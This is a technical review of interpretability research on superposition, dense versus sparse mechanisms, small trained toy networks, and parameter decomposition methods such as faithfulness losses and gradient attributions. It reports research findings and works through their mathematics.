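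The design is worthwhile only in wide layers. Within the working range that one author gave, these circuits gain nothing from superposition at 1,000 neurons per layer. With 4,096 neurons per layer, the network could hold about 4,200 circuits, compared with 1,024 if each circuit had its own neurons.

### Gating in a trained language model

Bushnaq and colleagues found something similar in the attention layers of their 67-million-parameter language model. At each token, an attention layer computes a query and compares it with the keys for that token and every earlier one. The better a query and key match, the more information moves from the key's token to the query's. The strength of a match is a sum of products, one for every pair of query and key subcomponents. A query subcomponent therefore has no effect if no matching key is present.

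One query subcomponent in the model's second attention layer responds strongly to most linking verbs (words such as "is" and "seems"), including the verb in "he was". But it usually matters only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", because the two key subcomponents that match it best respond to those words. The feature is therefore present much more often than the mechanism matters. The matching is not very precise, and it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

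The same layer contains mechanisms that depend on position. Three key subcomponents matter almost only on the first few tokens of a text, and two query subcomponents tend to be active just after the first token. Every token has a position, but the model needs these subcomponents on very few tokens.

These examples show that a trained network can combine common features with rarely needed mechanisms, but they are weaker evidence that superposition is the reason. The layer uses only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, and each matrix has room for 768 independent directions, so the model could have kept all of these mechanisms separate without superposition.

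### One mechanism for many sparse features

Features can also be sparse while a mechanism is dense, because a mechanism that serves many rare features can be in use on almost every input. In Sharkey's proposed toy model with a rotation, the network needs the rotation whenever any feature is active. With five independent features, each active on 5% of inputs, it needs the rotation on 23% of inputs. With 100 such features, the figure is 99.4%.

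Braun and colleagues use a more general example, a hidden layer that applies one $d$-dimensional linear map to text. A transcoder could describe this map with more and more latents, each active on fewer inputs. Their method should find a single $d$-dimensional component, because smaller pieces that each worked alone would no longer sum to the original weights. Braun and colleagues describe components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm", not representations of properties of the input.

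Having few active latents is therefore no evidence that the mechanisms behind them are sparse. In this example, a large dictionary would have different active latents for each kind of text, even though the network did the same thing each time.

### The cost of mechanisms that are always on

A circuit that is always active gains nothing from sharing neurons. In the earlier example, with four active circuits of width 8, the network had a capacity of 16,384 circuits. Adding an always-active circuit that shares neurons with the rest raises the number of active circuits from four to five and lowers the capacity to about 10,500. If the network instead sets aside eight neurons for this circuit, the capacity falls only to about 16,300.

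A few always-on mechanisms therefore use little of the network's capacity if they have their own neurons. A hundred would take up 800 neurons and reduce the capacity for other circuits by about a third. The theory allows dense mechanisms but predicts that they should be few or small in a network that relies heavily on superposition.

In parameter decomposition, a component that is always active adds one to the number of components needed on every input. Braun and colleagues, for example, did not decompose their networks' biases and treated them as a single component of this kind.

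In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, training produced mechanisms that are almost always active. One query subcomponent matters on 96.7% of tokens, and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. They account for about two of the 205 subcomponents that the model needs on an average token. Together they direct attention to the most recent tokens across several attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. When the researchers ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent in the layer made no visible difference.

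The same query subcomponent also takes part in a conditional computation, in which it interacts with a key subcomponent that matters on only 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Whether a mechanism counts as always on can therefore depend on how researchers group the subcomponents. Some of the density may also be an artefact of the method. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that certain subcomponents combined two unrelated computations, one for positive and one for negative inputs, which would make them seem to matter on more tokens than either computation does.

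### Latents that fire on many tokens

Some latents in sparse autoencoders are active very often, even though the autoencoders are trained for sparsity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the densest latents in several autoencoders for GPT-2 small. The two densest were the same in every autoencoder. One fired on about 40% of tokens and was more active later in the text, while the other fired on about 35% and was more active earlier. Many of the densest latents also came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, which the paper suggested was a failure of training.

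Later evidence suggests that dense latents come from the language model itself. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from one layer's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. The result was the same for two dictionary sizes.

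Sun and colleagues also offer a simpler interpretation of the opposite pairs. A latent cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The quantity is then denser than either latent. If each latent in a pair fires on 40% of tokens and they never fire together, the quantity is nonzero on 80%.

Some dense latents track position. Sun and colleagues measured how far the activations pointed along each latent's direction in 5,000 texts, and correlated this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Latents for the position in a sentence or paragraph appeared mainly in the first ten layers, and latents for the position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. They attribute the density of these latents to position always being relevant to the next token. For instance, a model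 has to track the length of a sentence so far to predict where it will end.

Position may well be relevant everywhere, but the frequency of a latent only measures how often a direction is active. The same dense latent would appear whether the model reads that direction with one mechanism needed on every token or with hundreds of gated mechanisms that each use the position once in a while.

One group of dense latents near the end of the model lies largely in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token comes next. Removing one of these directions changed the uncertainty of the model's predictions much more than removing a random latent's direction did. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the scale factor of the normalisation step, which rescales the activations on every token. So in this case a dense feature appears to feed a dense operation.

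Another group of latents looks more compatible with gating. They stay active over long stretches of text and seem to track its current topic, but the topic differs from text to text. In one passage, a pair of them distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and used a second language model to classify which topic the resulting text was closer to. For the pairs that responded best, the second model classified 2% to 5% of cases as unclear when it compared the text with examples from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. Different mechanisms might read the same direction in different contexts, although the experiment does not identify what reads it.

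Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, in which case the underlying features would not be dense. Dense latents are also active together so often that an autoencoder can represent their subspace equally well with directions that the model does not use. The paper suggests parameter decomposition as one way to find features that are not sparse. To determine how dense the mechanisms are, researchers would have to ablate, one input at a time, the weights that read a dense direction.

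### The four combinations

The examples below cover every combination of dense and sparse. The rotation is hypothetical, and the two examples in the bottom row come from the language model of Bushnaq and colleagues.

| | Sparse mechanisms | Dense mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse features** | The toy model of superposition, where each rare feature has its own column of weights | One rotation that serves 100 features, each active on 5% of inputs |
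| **Dense features** | Position in a text, with key subcomponents that matter only on the first few tokens | Attention to recent tokens, where the signals that the query and key subcomponents read are present on almost every token |

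## Whether trained small networks follow the theory

The hand-built constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might find a different solution. To check, researchers train networks on tasks with more functions than neurons and then analyze how the trained networks work. The solution gradient descent finds depends heavily on the loss function, and the networks researchers understand best have only one layer of neurons.

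### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

The most disputed example is the compressed computation model of Braun and colleagues. It learns to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs. Most inputs are zero at any one time, and the rest are between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ gives each input its own direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. An MLP with 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its output back, and the transpose of $W_E$ then maps the stream to 100 outputs. The stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLP only has to supply the 100 ReLUs.

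One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so the naive solution is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than the naive solution and spread each function over several neurons.

That looked like computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should. They called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two. They had built the model to test their decomposition method, which found a component for each of the 100 functions.

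### Where the advantage came from

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, work they first presented at a 2025 workshop, traced the lower loss to the residual stream. The 100 directions in $W_E$ are only nearly perpendicular, so reading an input back also picks up a little of the others. If we write $W_E^\top W_E = I - M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ holds the overlaps, the network's output is

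$$x - Mx + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}x).$$

The target is $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the MLP really has to learn

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx.$$

The second term mixes the inputs with each other. Its entries are small, typically about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$, but each output receives 99 of them.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer MLP on this target and got the same results as the original model. When they set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution's loss of 0.0833 per feature on sparse inputs. They also continued training a network without mixing after it had been trained with mixing. Its loss went straight back to the naive level, so the mixing had not merely helped training find a good solution to the original task.

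When features are active one at a time, no choice of weights can achieve a lower squared error than the naive solution. If only feature $j$ is active and it is positive, the output is $x_j$ times column $j$ of a fixed matrix $B = W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in})$, because the network has no biases. $B$ is a 100 × 100 matrix with rank at most 50, because the network has only 50 neurons. Without mixing, $B$ should equal the identity. A matrix of rank at most 50 differs from the 100-dimensional identity by a total squared error of at least 50, which is exactly what the naive solution loses by dropping 50 features.

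Mixing changes the target for $B$ to $I + M$, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. The network can keep the 50 directions that matter most and lose less than half of the total. The trained weights fit this account. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50-dimensional subspace corresponding to the largest eigenvalues of $M$, and that the product $W_{out}W_{in}$ preserved about 50 directions and strongly shrank the rest.

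They also varied the typical size of the entries of $M$ from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell until the size reached about 0.03, then rose again. A rough calculation for a random symmetric $M$ gives a similar curve. If the network outputs nothing for negative inputs, the lowest loss it could reach is about 0.063, at an entry size of about 0.028. Above that size, the mixing raises the loss on negative inputs, where the network ignores it, by more than it lowers the loss on positive ones.

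Some of the mechanism is still unexplained. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from $M$ alone, using a factorisation in which one factor has no negative entries. These weights beat the naive solution for a range of mixing strengths, but the trained network did better still and had sparser weights. Shi and colleagues point out that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars. The central finding still looks safe, because the advantage disappeared in both tests without mixing, as the rank argument predicts.

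The network had nevertheless appeared to compute in superposition, because it responded to all 100 features in much the same way and its neurons together supplied around 70% of each function. A similar response to every feature is therefore weak evidence of computation in superposition unless the target is clean.

### Changing the loss

The rank argument sets a minimum for the total squared error but doesn't determine how a network distributes that error. The naive solution makes 50 errors of size 1. Another solution with the same total squared error could have an error of 0.5 on each feature's own output and leak about 0.05 into each of the other 99 outputs. If we add up fourth powers instead of squares, the total is 50 for the naive solution and about 6.3 for the one that spreads the error across all features.

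Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, made this change. They removed the residual connection, which sets $M$ to zero, and trained 50 neurons without biases to compute the ReLU of 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs. Under squared error, the network learned the naive solution. Under the fourth-power loss, it learned all 100 functions about equally well, with a loss 28 times lower than the naive solution's.

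The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, measures how evenly a network treats its features, and a lower ratio means more even treatment. The ratio was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8. It varied by at most 0.003 across random seeds, so the low ratio is not specific to an exponent of four.

After training, each feature has large positive weights, around 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, and weights of about −0.02 to the rest. Each neuron has large weights from 10 to 12 features. The set of neurons to which a feature has large weights acts as its codeword, which the output weights decode by approximately inverting the input weights.

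Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by moving the activations that one feature produced onto another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the network's largest output was then the one for the second feature.

They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Random codewords of length five gave 1.90 times the trained loss, which fell to 1.12 times when the researchers balanced the load on the neurons and rearranged the codewords to overlap less. So it hardly matters which neurons each feature uses, as long as features share few of them. The hand-built circuits rely on the same principle.

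Sharing weakens the network's outputs. When a single feature is active, its output is only about 81% of the correct value, because a stronger response would also leak more into the outputs of inactive features.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but only when the loss rewards it. By total squared error, the even solution is no better than ignoring half the features, at least when they are active one at a time. Language models minimise a different loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability they give to the correct next token. Shi and colleagues add that the codewords resemble the theoretical construction of Hänni and colleagues but lack its guarantees, which apply to on-off inputs.

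Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers on the model, so results from other groups are useful. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and compared the two losses. For each network, they also calculated the number of active features below which a linear read-out with a threshold can always tell, for every feature, whether it is on. The table gives this number. These networks had twice as many features as neurons.

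| Neurons | Fourth-power loss | Untrained random weights | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 4.43 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 6.24 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 8.91 | 1.07 |

Squared error again fails as soon as two features are active. The middle column shows that random weights achieve most of what training with the fourth-power loss does. The trained networks' advantage over random ones shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Borobia and colleagues trained every network for the same number of steps, so the widest ones may have needed more.

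The remaining gain comes from training the input weights. When the researchers froze random input weights and trained only the output weights, networks with 200 neurons reached 5.9, slightly less than untrained networks.

### A network for the AND of every pair

A second task comes directly from the theory of Hänni and colleagues, who had shown how one layer can compute the AND of every pair of sparse on-off inputs. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to do this. The standard version had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, with exactly three inputs on at a time. A second set of weights read all 4,950 ANDs from the neurons.

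When three inputs are on, only three pairs have both inputs on, while 291 have one on and 4,656 have none, so a network could score well by always outputting zero. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that the three kinds of pair counted equally.

In the theoretical construction, each neuron is connected to a small random subset of the inputs, but in the trained network every neuron was connected to every input. Each neuron used only two different weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others, in no visible pattern.

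To see how this computes an AND, pick any two inputs. The neurons fall into four groups, according to whether they give each of these inputs the positive or the negative weight. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, the groups have these activations:

| Inputs that are on | Both weights positive (56% of neurons) | Only the first positive (19%) | Only the second positive (19%) | Both negative (6%) |
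|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by four gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. A third active input disturbs every neuron, but the output weights average over hundreds of neurons, so most of the disturbance cancels. Every neuron contributed to every AND, even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own.

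Newgas offers two explanations for the dense solution. The first is that the dense circuit should be more accurate when $s$, the number of active inputs, is small enough. With $m$ inputs and $d$ neurons, the variance of the error should grow like $s^2/d$ in the dense circuit and like $s/(\sqrt{d}\log^2 m)$ in the sparse one. The second is that Newgas trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

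The first explanation is hard to apply to a network this small. The sparse construction connects each input to a neuron with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$. With $m = 100$ inputs and $d = 1{,}000$ neurons, this is about 0.67 using natural logarithms, so even the sparse construction would give a dense circuit. The experiment therefore does not show that training favors dense circuits in networks large enough for the two designs to differ clearly.

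Training also mattered less than one might expect from the tidy weights. In an earlier account by Newgas, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a network with frozen random input weights had a loss worse by only a constant factor. A commenter there noted that the original theory paper included a dense construction with random Gaussian weights. The trained network thus departs from that paper's sparse design, but not from everything the paper proposed.

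Networks trained on other tasks can develop more structure. In a 2025 experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, Adler and others trained networks on formulas made of selected pairwise ANDs. The signs of the learned weights revealed channels that routed inputs to particular outputs.

### Sharing neurons and being in use

Newgas concluded that dense circuits are a problem for methods that search for a circuit as a sparse subset of a network's connections. In the pairwise-AND network no such subset exists, because each output uses all 1,000 neurons. Parameter decomposition does not depend on such a subset, because it requires only that each input use few components, and each component can involve many neurons.

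The input weights of this network show the difference. As in the toy model of superposition, we can split them into 100 columns, one per input. Each column affects all 1,000 neurons, but the network needs only three columns when three inputs are on.

It is less clear how many of the output weights matter. Each AND has its own row of weights. If its two inputs are not both on, the contributions to that row nearly cancel, so the output is close to zero with or without the row. By this reasoning, only three of the 4,950 rows matter. But the cancellation is imperfect, and a decomposition that also had to reproduce the network's small errors would need many more rows.

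Dense use of neurons is therefore compatible with sparse mechanisms. The criterion would fail if most circuits were in use at the same time, and the experiment agrees with the theory on this point. Newgas found that the network began to lose its circuit when about 10 or more inputs were active, especially when it had no more neurons than inputs. In some runs it output about 0.4 for each active member of a pair, so it computed a sum instead of an AND.

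The dense solution is a bigger problem for researchers who work from activations, because they can read out functions that the network never uses, as in the random networks of Hänni and colleagues. For example, the same four groups of neurons can be combined into XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on.

### The missing second layer

These networks all have only one layer, so they avoid the propagation error, the worst noise in the theory, which first appears in the second layer. The theorists who corrected the circuit construction in June 2025 therefore warned that one-layer networks do not have to learn to suppress it.

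One of them ran a preliminary test of the prediction that this noise forces each circuit to use few neurons. In one-layer networks trained on clean inputs, the circuits did not connect sparsely to the neurons. They did when the researcher added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer. These networks were trained with squared error, which the researcher considers the wrong loss because it allows two circuits to use exactly the same neurons.

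The codeword network is probably too crowded to work with more layers. It fits 100 circuits of width 1 into 50 neurons, so $T(d/D)^2$ is 0.04. That is ten times the limit that one *Rotations in Superposition* author gave for circuits that run through several layers.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim came closest to testing noisy inputs when they compressed the 100 features into 50 dimensions before passing them to the neurons. Their measure of unevenness rose from 0.03 to 0.20, still far below the 0.999 of the naive solution. It was 0.06 in a network ten times larger, with 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons. They did not check whether these networks also used codewords. They leave open whether superposition still arises in networks with several layers, and whether training would produce anything like the error-correction layers that Hänni and colleagues had to add by hand.

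## Faithfulness: components that sum to the network's own weights

To find out what a trained network's weights contain, researchers have to turn the theory into training objectives. The first is faithfulness, which requires the components to sum to the network's existing weights.

### The loss

Braun and colleagues train the components $P_1, \dots, P_C$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\left\|\theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c\right\|^2,$$

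where $\theta^*$ is the vector of the network's $N$ weights. The loss is zero only if the sum is exact.

Faithfulness is a stricter requirement than reproducing the network's behaviour, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Components that summed to these altered weights would reproduce the original network's output exactly but have a nonzero faithfulness loss.

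In the first method, each component was as large as the whole network. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced these components with rank-one subcomponents of each weight matrix. They used the same squared error, measured between each matrix $W^l$ and the sum of its subcomponents, $\sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

### A remainder that must not matter

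A small loss does not guarantee that the missing part is harmless. The loss is an average over all weights, so a small mechanism that the components left out would hardly raise it. The adversarial method of 2026 therefore gives the missing part a component of its own:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top.$$

With this remainder included, the sum is exact by definition. Training treats the remainder as unnecessary by fixing its causal importance at 0, so the output should stay the same however much of it the ablations remove. Whether the network uses the remainder therefore matters more than its size.

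The size of the remainder still matters because the remainder can have any rank, so it could hide more computation than a subcomponent could, and the training against ablation is imperfect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore kept the squared error as a penalty on the remainder, and trained on that penalty alone for the first 400 steps. In their language model, removing the remainder while leaving every subcomponent on raised the cross-entropy loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, but the original model had reached 2.72 after about 82% of its training compute. The decomposition covers the attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, and omits the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back.

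A decomposition can account for every weight and still class much of a matrix as unused. For example, the 15 query subcomponents in the second attention layer sum to a matrix of rank at most 15, when the maximum possible rank is 768. The rest of the query matrix belongs to the remainder or to subcomponents that are almost never needed.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) give the remainder a larger role in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They look only for the mechanisms behind a chosen set of inputs, such as code in CSS, the language that styles web pages. Training ablates the remainder on CSS but leaves it fully on for other text. The subcomponents therefore no longer have to sum to the weights alone, and the remainder holds every mechanism that isn't used on CSS. This produced 1,638 subcomponents for the same language model, compared with 9,972 in the full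 decomposition, with about 7% of the compute.

The method needs text beyond the prompts being studied. Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, built on the stochastic method and, according to Vigouroux and Sharkey, ran it only on isolated prompts. Activations from a few prompts span only a small part of the activation space, so the subcomponents are arbitrary in all other directions. When Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this on two prompts in a 12-layer model, the subcomponents reproduced the correct outputs for those prompts, but ablating them disrupted the model's outputs on unrelated text.

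A remainder can also hide real mechanisms. If a network does the same job in two ways, the subcomponents may capture one while the other is left in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey consider this problem unsolved for full decompositions too, and possibly worse for targeted ones.

### Rebuilding activations with a different model

Dictionary training has no comparable link to the weights. Each MLP in the 67-million-parameter model has about 4.7 million weights in its two matrices. A transcoder with 32,000 latents, one of the sizes Bushnaq and colleagues trained for comparison, has roughly 50 million, and none of these corresponds to a particular weight in the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to edit that model precisely or to predict how it will behave on different data.

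Subcomponents can also take up a lot of storage. The 9,728 available in each layer contain at least 14.9 million numbers, while the layer itself has 7.1 million weights. But the subcomponents and the remainder must sum to those 7.1 million weights, and they use the network's own nonlinearities, so turning them all on gives the original network. A transcoder has to approximate the layer's function with a finite number of latents, and Braun and colleagues therefore expect some error to remain at any size.

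Some methods decompose a network's weights without requiring the components to sum to them. Christensen and Riggs contrast methods that do require this with Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which finds directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradients of individual examples. Cao and colleagues train their components to reproduce a matrix's output on real activations. Adding the earlier losses for the sum and for ablation worsened many of their measures for a transcoder and had mixed effects on the adversarial method.

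Their components were still useful for editing weights. They subtracted selected components from a weight matrix in the language model Qwen-3-8B and measured how much the intended feature changed relative to all others. The edit was 6.7 times as selective as subtracting random components, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. An exact sum is therefore unnecessary for some practical purposes. However, these tests measure whether individual components are useful, and a set of useful components can still omit part of what the matrix does.

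### More components than the rank

Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces that sum to it exactly:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $r$ is the rank and each $\sigma_i$ is a positive number. The directions $u_i$ are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_i$. This makes the pieces easy to compute but limits their number to $r$, because a plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions.

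The pentagon in the toy model with five features therefore gives only two pieces. If the columns have length 1, both singular values are $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. Because they are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid, and the decomposition doesn't single out the features. At best, one feature lies along one of the two directions and needs one piece, while the other four need both. An input with a single active feature then needs 1.8 pieces on average. If we cut the matrix into its five columns instead, such an input needs only one piece.

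Allowing more pieces than the rank makes this second split possible, but the pieces' directions can no longer all be perpendicular, so the method needs another criterion for choosing them. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to a singular value decomposition with extra pieces, grouped by their effects on the rest of the network. The standard decomposition uses only the entries of one matrix, so it ignores which inputs occur and which outputs a later ReLU sets to zero, and it cannot find a mechanism that spans several layers.

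Being able to use more subcomponents than a matrix's rank has mattered less so far in the language model. Its 24 decomposed matrices each have rank 768 at most, so singular value decomposition could produce up to 18,432 pieces in total, while the adversarial method used 9,972. Some individual matrices may have more subcomponents than their rank, but the clearest evidence that a decomposition needs this freedom still comes from toy models.

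### Why weights should not split like features

Enlarging a dictionary often causes feature splitting, where several narrower, sparser latents replace one broad latent. Braun and colleagues argued that faithfulness should prevent this for a linear map, and a rotation $R$ of the plane illustrates how.

Suppose a transcoder has 20 latents that read evenly spaced directions around the circle, and only the closest one is active. If latent $k$ reads direction $d_k$ and writes $Rd_k$, the output is off by at most 9 degrees, and the error is at most 16% of the input's length. With 200 latents, the error falls below 2%. Each input still activates one latent, and each latent is active a tenth as often. The dictionary loss does not limit how many latents can be added this way to reduce the error.

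Now try the same thing with weights. Two latents that read opposite directions correspond to the same rank-one matrix, so the 20 latents give ten matrices $R d_k d_k^\top$. Their sum is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} R\, d_k d_k^\top = 5R,$$

which is five times too large. We can correct the sum by dividing each matrix by five, but then even the best-aligned one supplies only a fifth of the output, and the network needs practically all ten. Two perpendicular pieces would have been enough. Splitting therefore raises the number of needed components instead of lowering it. In $d$ dimensions, $N$ evenly spread pieces sum to $N/d$ times the map, so the same problem gets worse as $N$ grows.

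However, we could still make the sum exactly $R$ by keeping the ten matrices at full size and adding an eleventh component equal to $-4R$. Each input would still appear to need only one component if we switched off all the others. To rule this out, we have to test other combinations. With all ten matrices on and the eleventh off, the output is five times too long. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues therefore attributed the absence of splitting mainly to the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, whereas Braun and colleagues had attributed it to the sum requirement.

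Experiments on toy models also suggest that requiring components to sum to the network's weights is not enough. In 2025 Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, between the two steps of the five-feature model. The stochastic method used two of the 20 subcomponents allowed for this 2 × 2 matrix, and it used ten in a larger version with ten hidden dimensions. The attribution-based method failed on these models, even though it used the same faithfulness loss.

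The two methods also gave different results for the compressed computation model. The attribution-based method split the MLP's output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were active together and so formed a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from setting the wrong number of active components in advance.

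### Many sets have the same sum

The loophole works for any network. We can choose the first $C-1$ components freely and set the last one to

$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c.$$

Braun and colleagues imagine a decomposition whose first components are separate expert networks, each trained for one of the original network's tasks. Any input needs only one expert, and the last component makes up the difference between the sum of the experts' weights and the original network's weights. This decomposition satisfies the faithfulness loss but reveals nothing about how the original network works. A lookup table with one component per training example could also satisfy the loss.

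Even without a correcting component, the sum leaves a lot of freedom. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ hold the directions that the subcomponents write and read, their sum is $UV^\top$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$UV^\top = (UM)(M^{-1}V^\top),$$

so every choice of $M$ gives another set of rank-one pieces with the same sum.

Smaller mistakes can go unnoticed in the same way. The attribution-based method's components for the five-feature model summed to $W$, even though the learned columns were too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component had also learned small amounts of the other mechanisms, which would make up the difference in the sum.

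### The assumption of parameter linearity

Faithfulness is a sensible objective only if mechanisms combine by addition. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity. It says that the mechanisms sum to $\theta^*$, and that for any input $x$,

$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c m_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*),$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $m_c = 1$ for every mechanism that the input needs, and each other $m_c$ can take any value from 0 to 1. In other words, we can remove any amount of any unneeded mechanism without much effect.

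The main theoretical support comes from constructions for computation in superposition, whose weight matrices are sums with one term per circuit. Removing an inactive circuit removes only the noise it contributes. Braun and colleagues estimate that the approximation holds up to an error about as large as the network's noise, and consider this a tentative reason to expect the same of real networks. This support is limited because theorists built these networks by adding circuits together, and trained networks may be structured differently.

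The approximation can also fail for carefully chosen ablations. Noise from many inactive circuits stays small because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. If we removed only the circuits with negative contributions, the positive noise would add up and could change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues would still like to count these inactive circuits as unneeded, so they do not require the approximation to hold under every possible ablation.

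In an early test on the compressed computation model, Braun and colleagues ablated random halves of the components, sparing those responsible for the active inputs. The loss usually rose only a little, but it rose more when an ablated component also contained part of the computation for an active input.

A network could violate the assumption if removing a mechanism halfway had a different effect from removing it completely. Suppose the output depends on a quantity $z$ through

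$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2),$$

which is 0 at $z=0$ and $z=2$ but 1 at $z=1$. If $z$ is otherwise 0, a mechanism that adds 2 to it has no effect on the output, whether we keep it or remove it entirely. Halving it changes the output from 0 to 1. Two mechanisms that cancel each other cause a similar problem, because we can remove both together but not either one alone.

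In both cases a decomposition method would have to count the mechanisms as needed. A high count of needed components could therefore mean that the network uses many mechanisms at once, or that its mechanisms do not simply add together. Braun and colleagues regard it as an empirical question whether larger networks satisfy the assumption.

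## Deciding which components an input uses

Components that sum to the network's weights are only useful if we can tell which ones each input needs. Unlike a latent, a component has no value that we can read off, so researchers have to define "in use" by the component's effect on the output.

A subcomponent's closest equivalent to a latent's value is the strength of its response to the current activations. For a subcomponent $uv^\top$ and an activation vector $a$, Bushnaq and colleagues measure this as $\|u\|\,v^\top a$. In superposition it is rarely exactly zero, because many unrelated features point slightly along $v$. One subcomponent in the third layer of their language model responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it responds to the two verbs with strengths of 12.7 and 19.1, and it is necessary on both. It also responds to the second "like", which is not a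 verb, with a strength of 2.9, but it is not necessary there. A cutoff of 5 would give the right answer for this sentence, but it would not work in general, because a later layer can suppress even a strong response.

### Gradient attributions

The most direct test is to ablate each component and run the network again. This takes one run per component, and far more if we also want to test combinations. Braun and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from gradients. If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, output $f_o$ changes by about the inner product of its gradient with $\delta$. Ablating component $P_c$ changes the weights by $-P_c$, so the gradient also gives an estimate for the ablation. The attribution combines these estimates over all $d$ outputs:

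$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\left(\sum_{i}\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\right)^2},$$

where $i$ runs over all the weights. One forward pass, plus one backward pass per output, is enough to score every component. The components with the highest scores count as active.

The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the component shrinks to nothing. Attention often breaks this assumption. An attention layer converts its match scores into attention weights with a softmax, a function that makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. With only two tokens to choose from, the weight on one of them is

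$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $s$ is the difference between the two scores. Suppose a single component is responsible for the whole difference, and $s = 10$. The attention weight is then 0.99995, and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.000045. The gradient predicts that ablating the component will lower the weight by 0.00045. In fact $s$ falls to 0 and the weight falls to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times as large. The softmax is saturated, so a component that fully determines where the model attends looks irrelevant.

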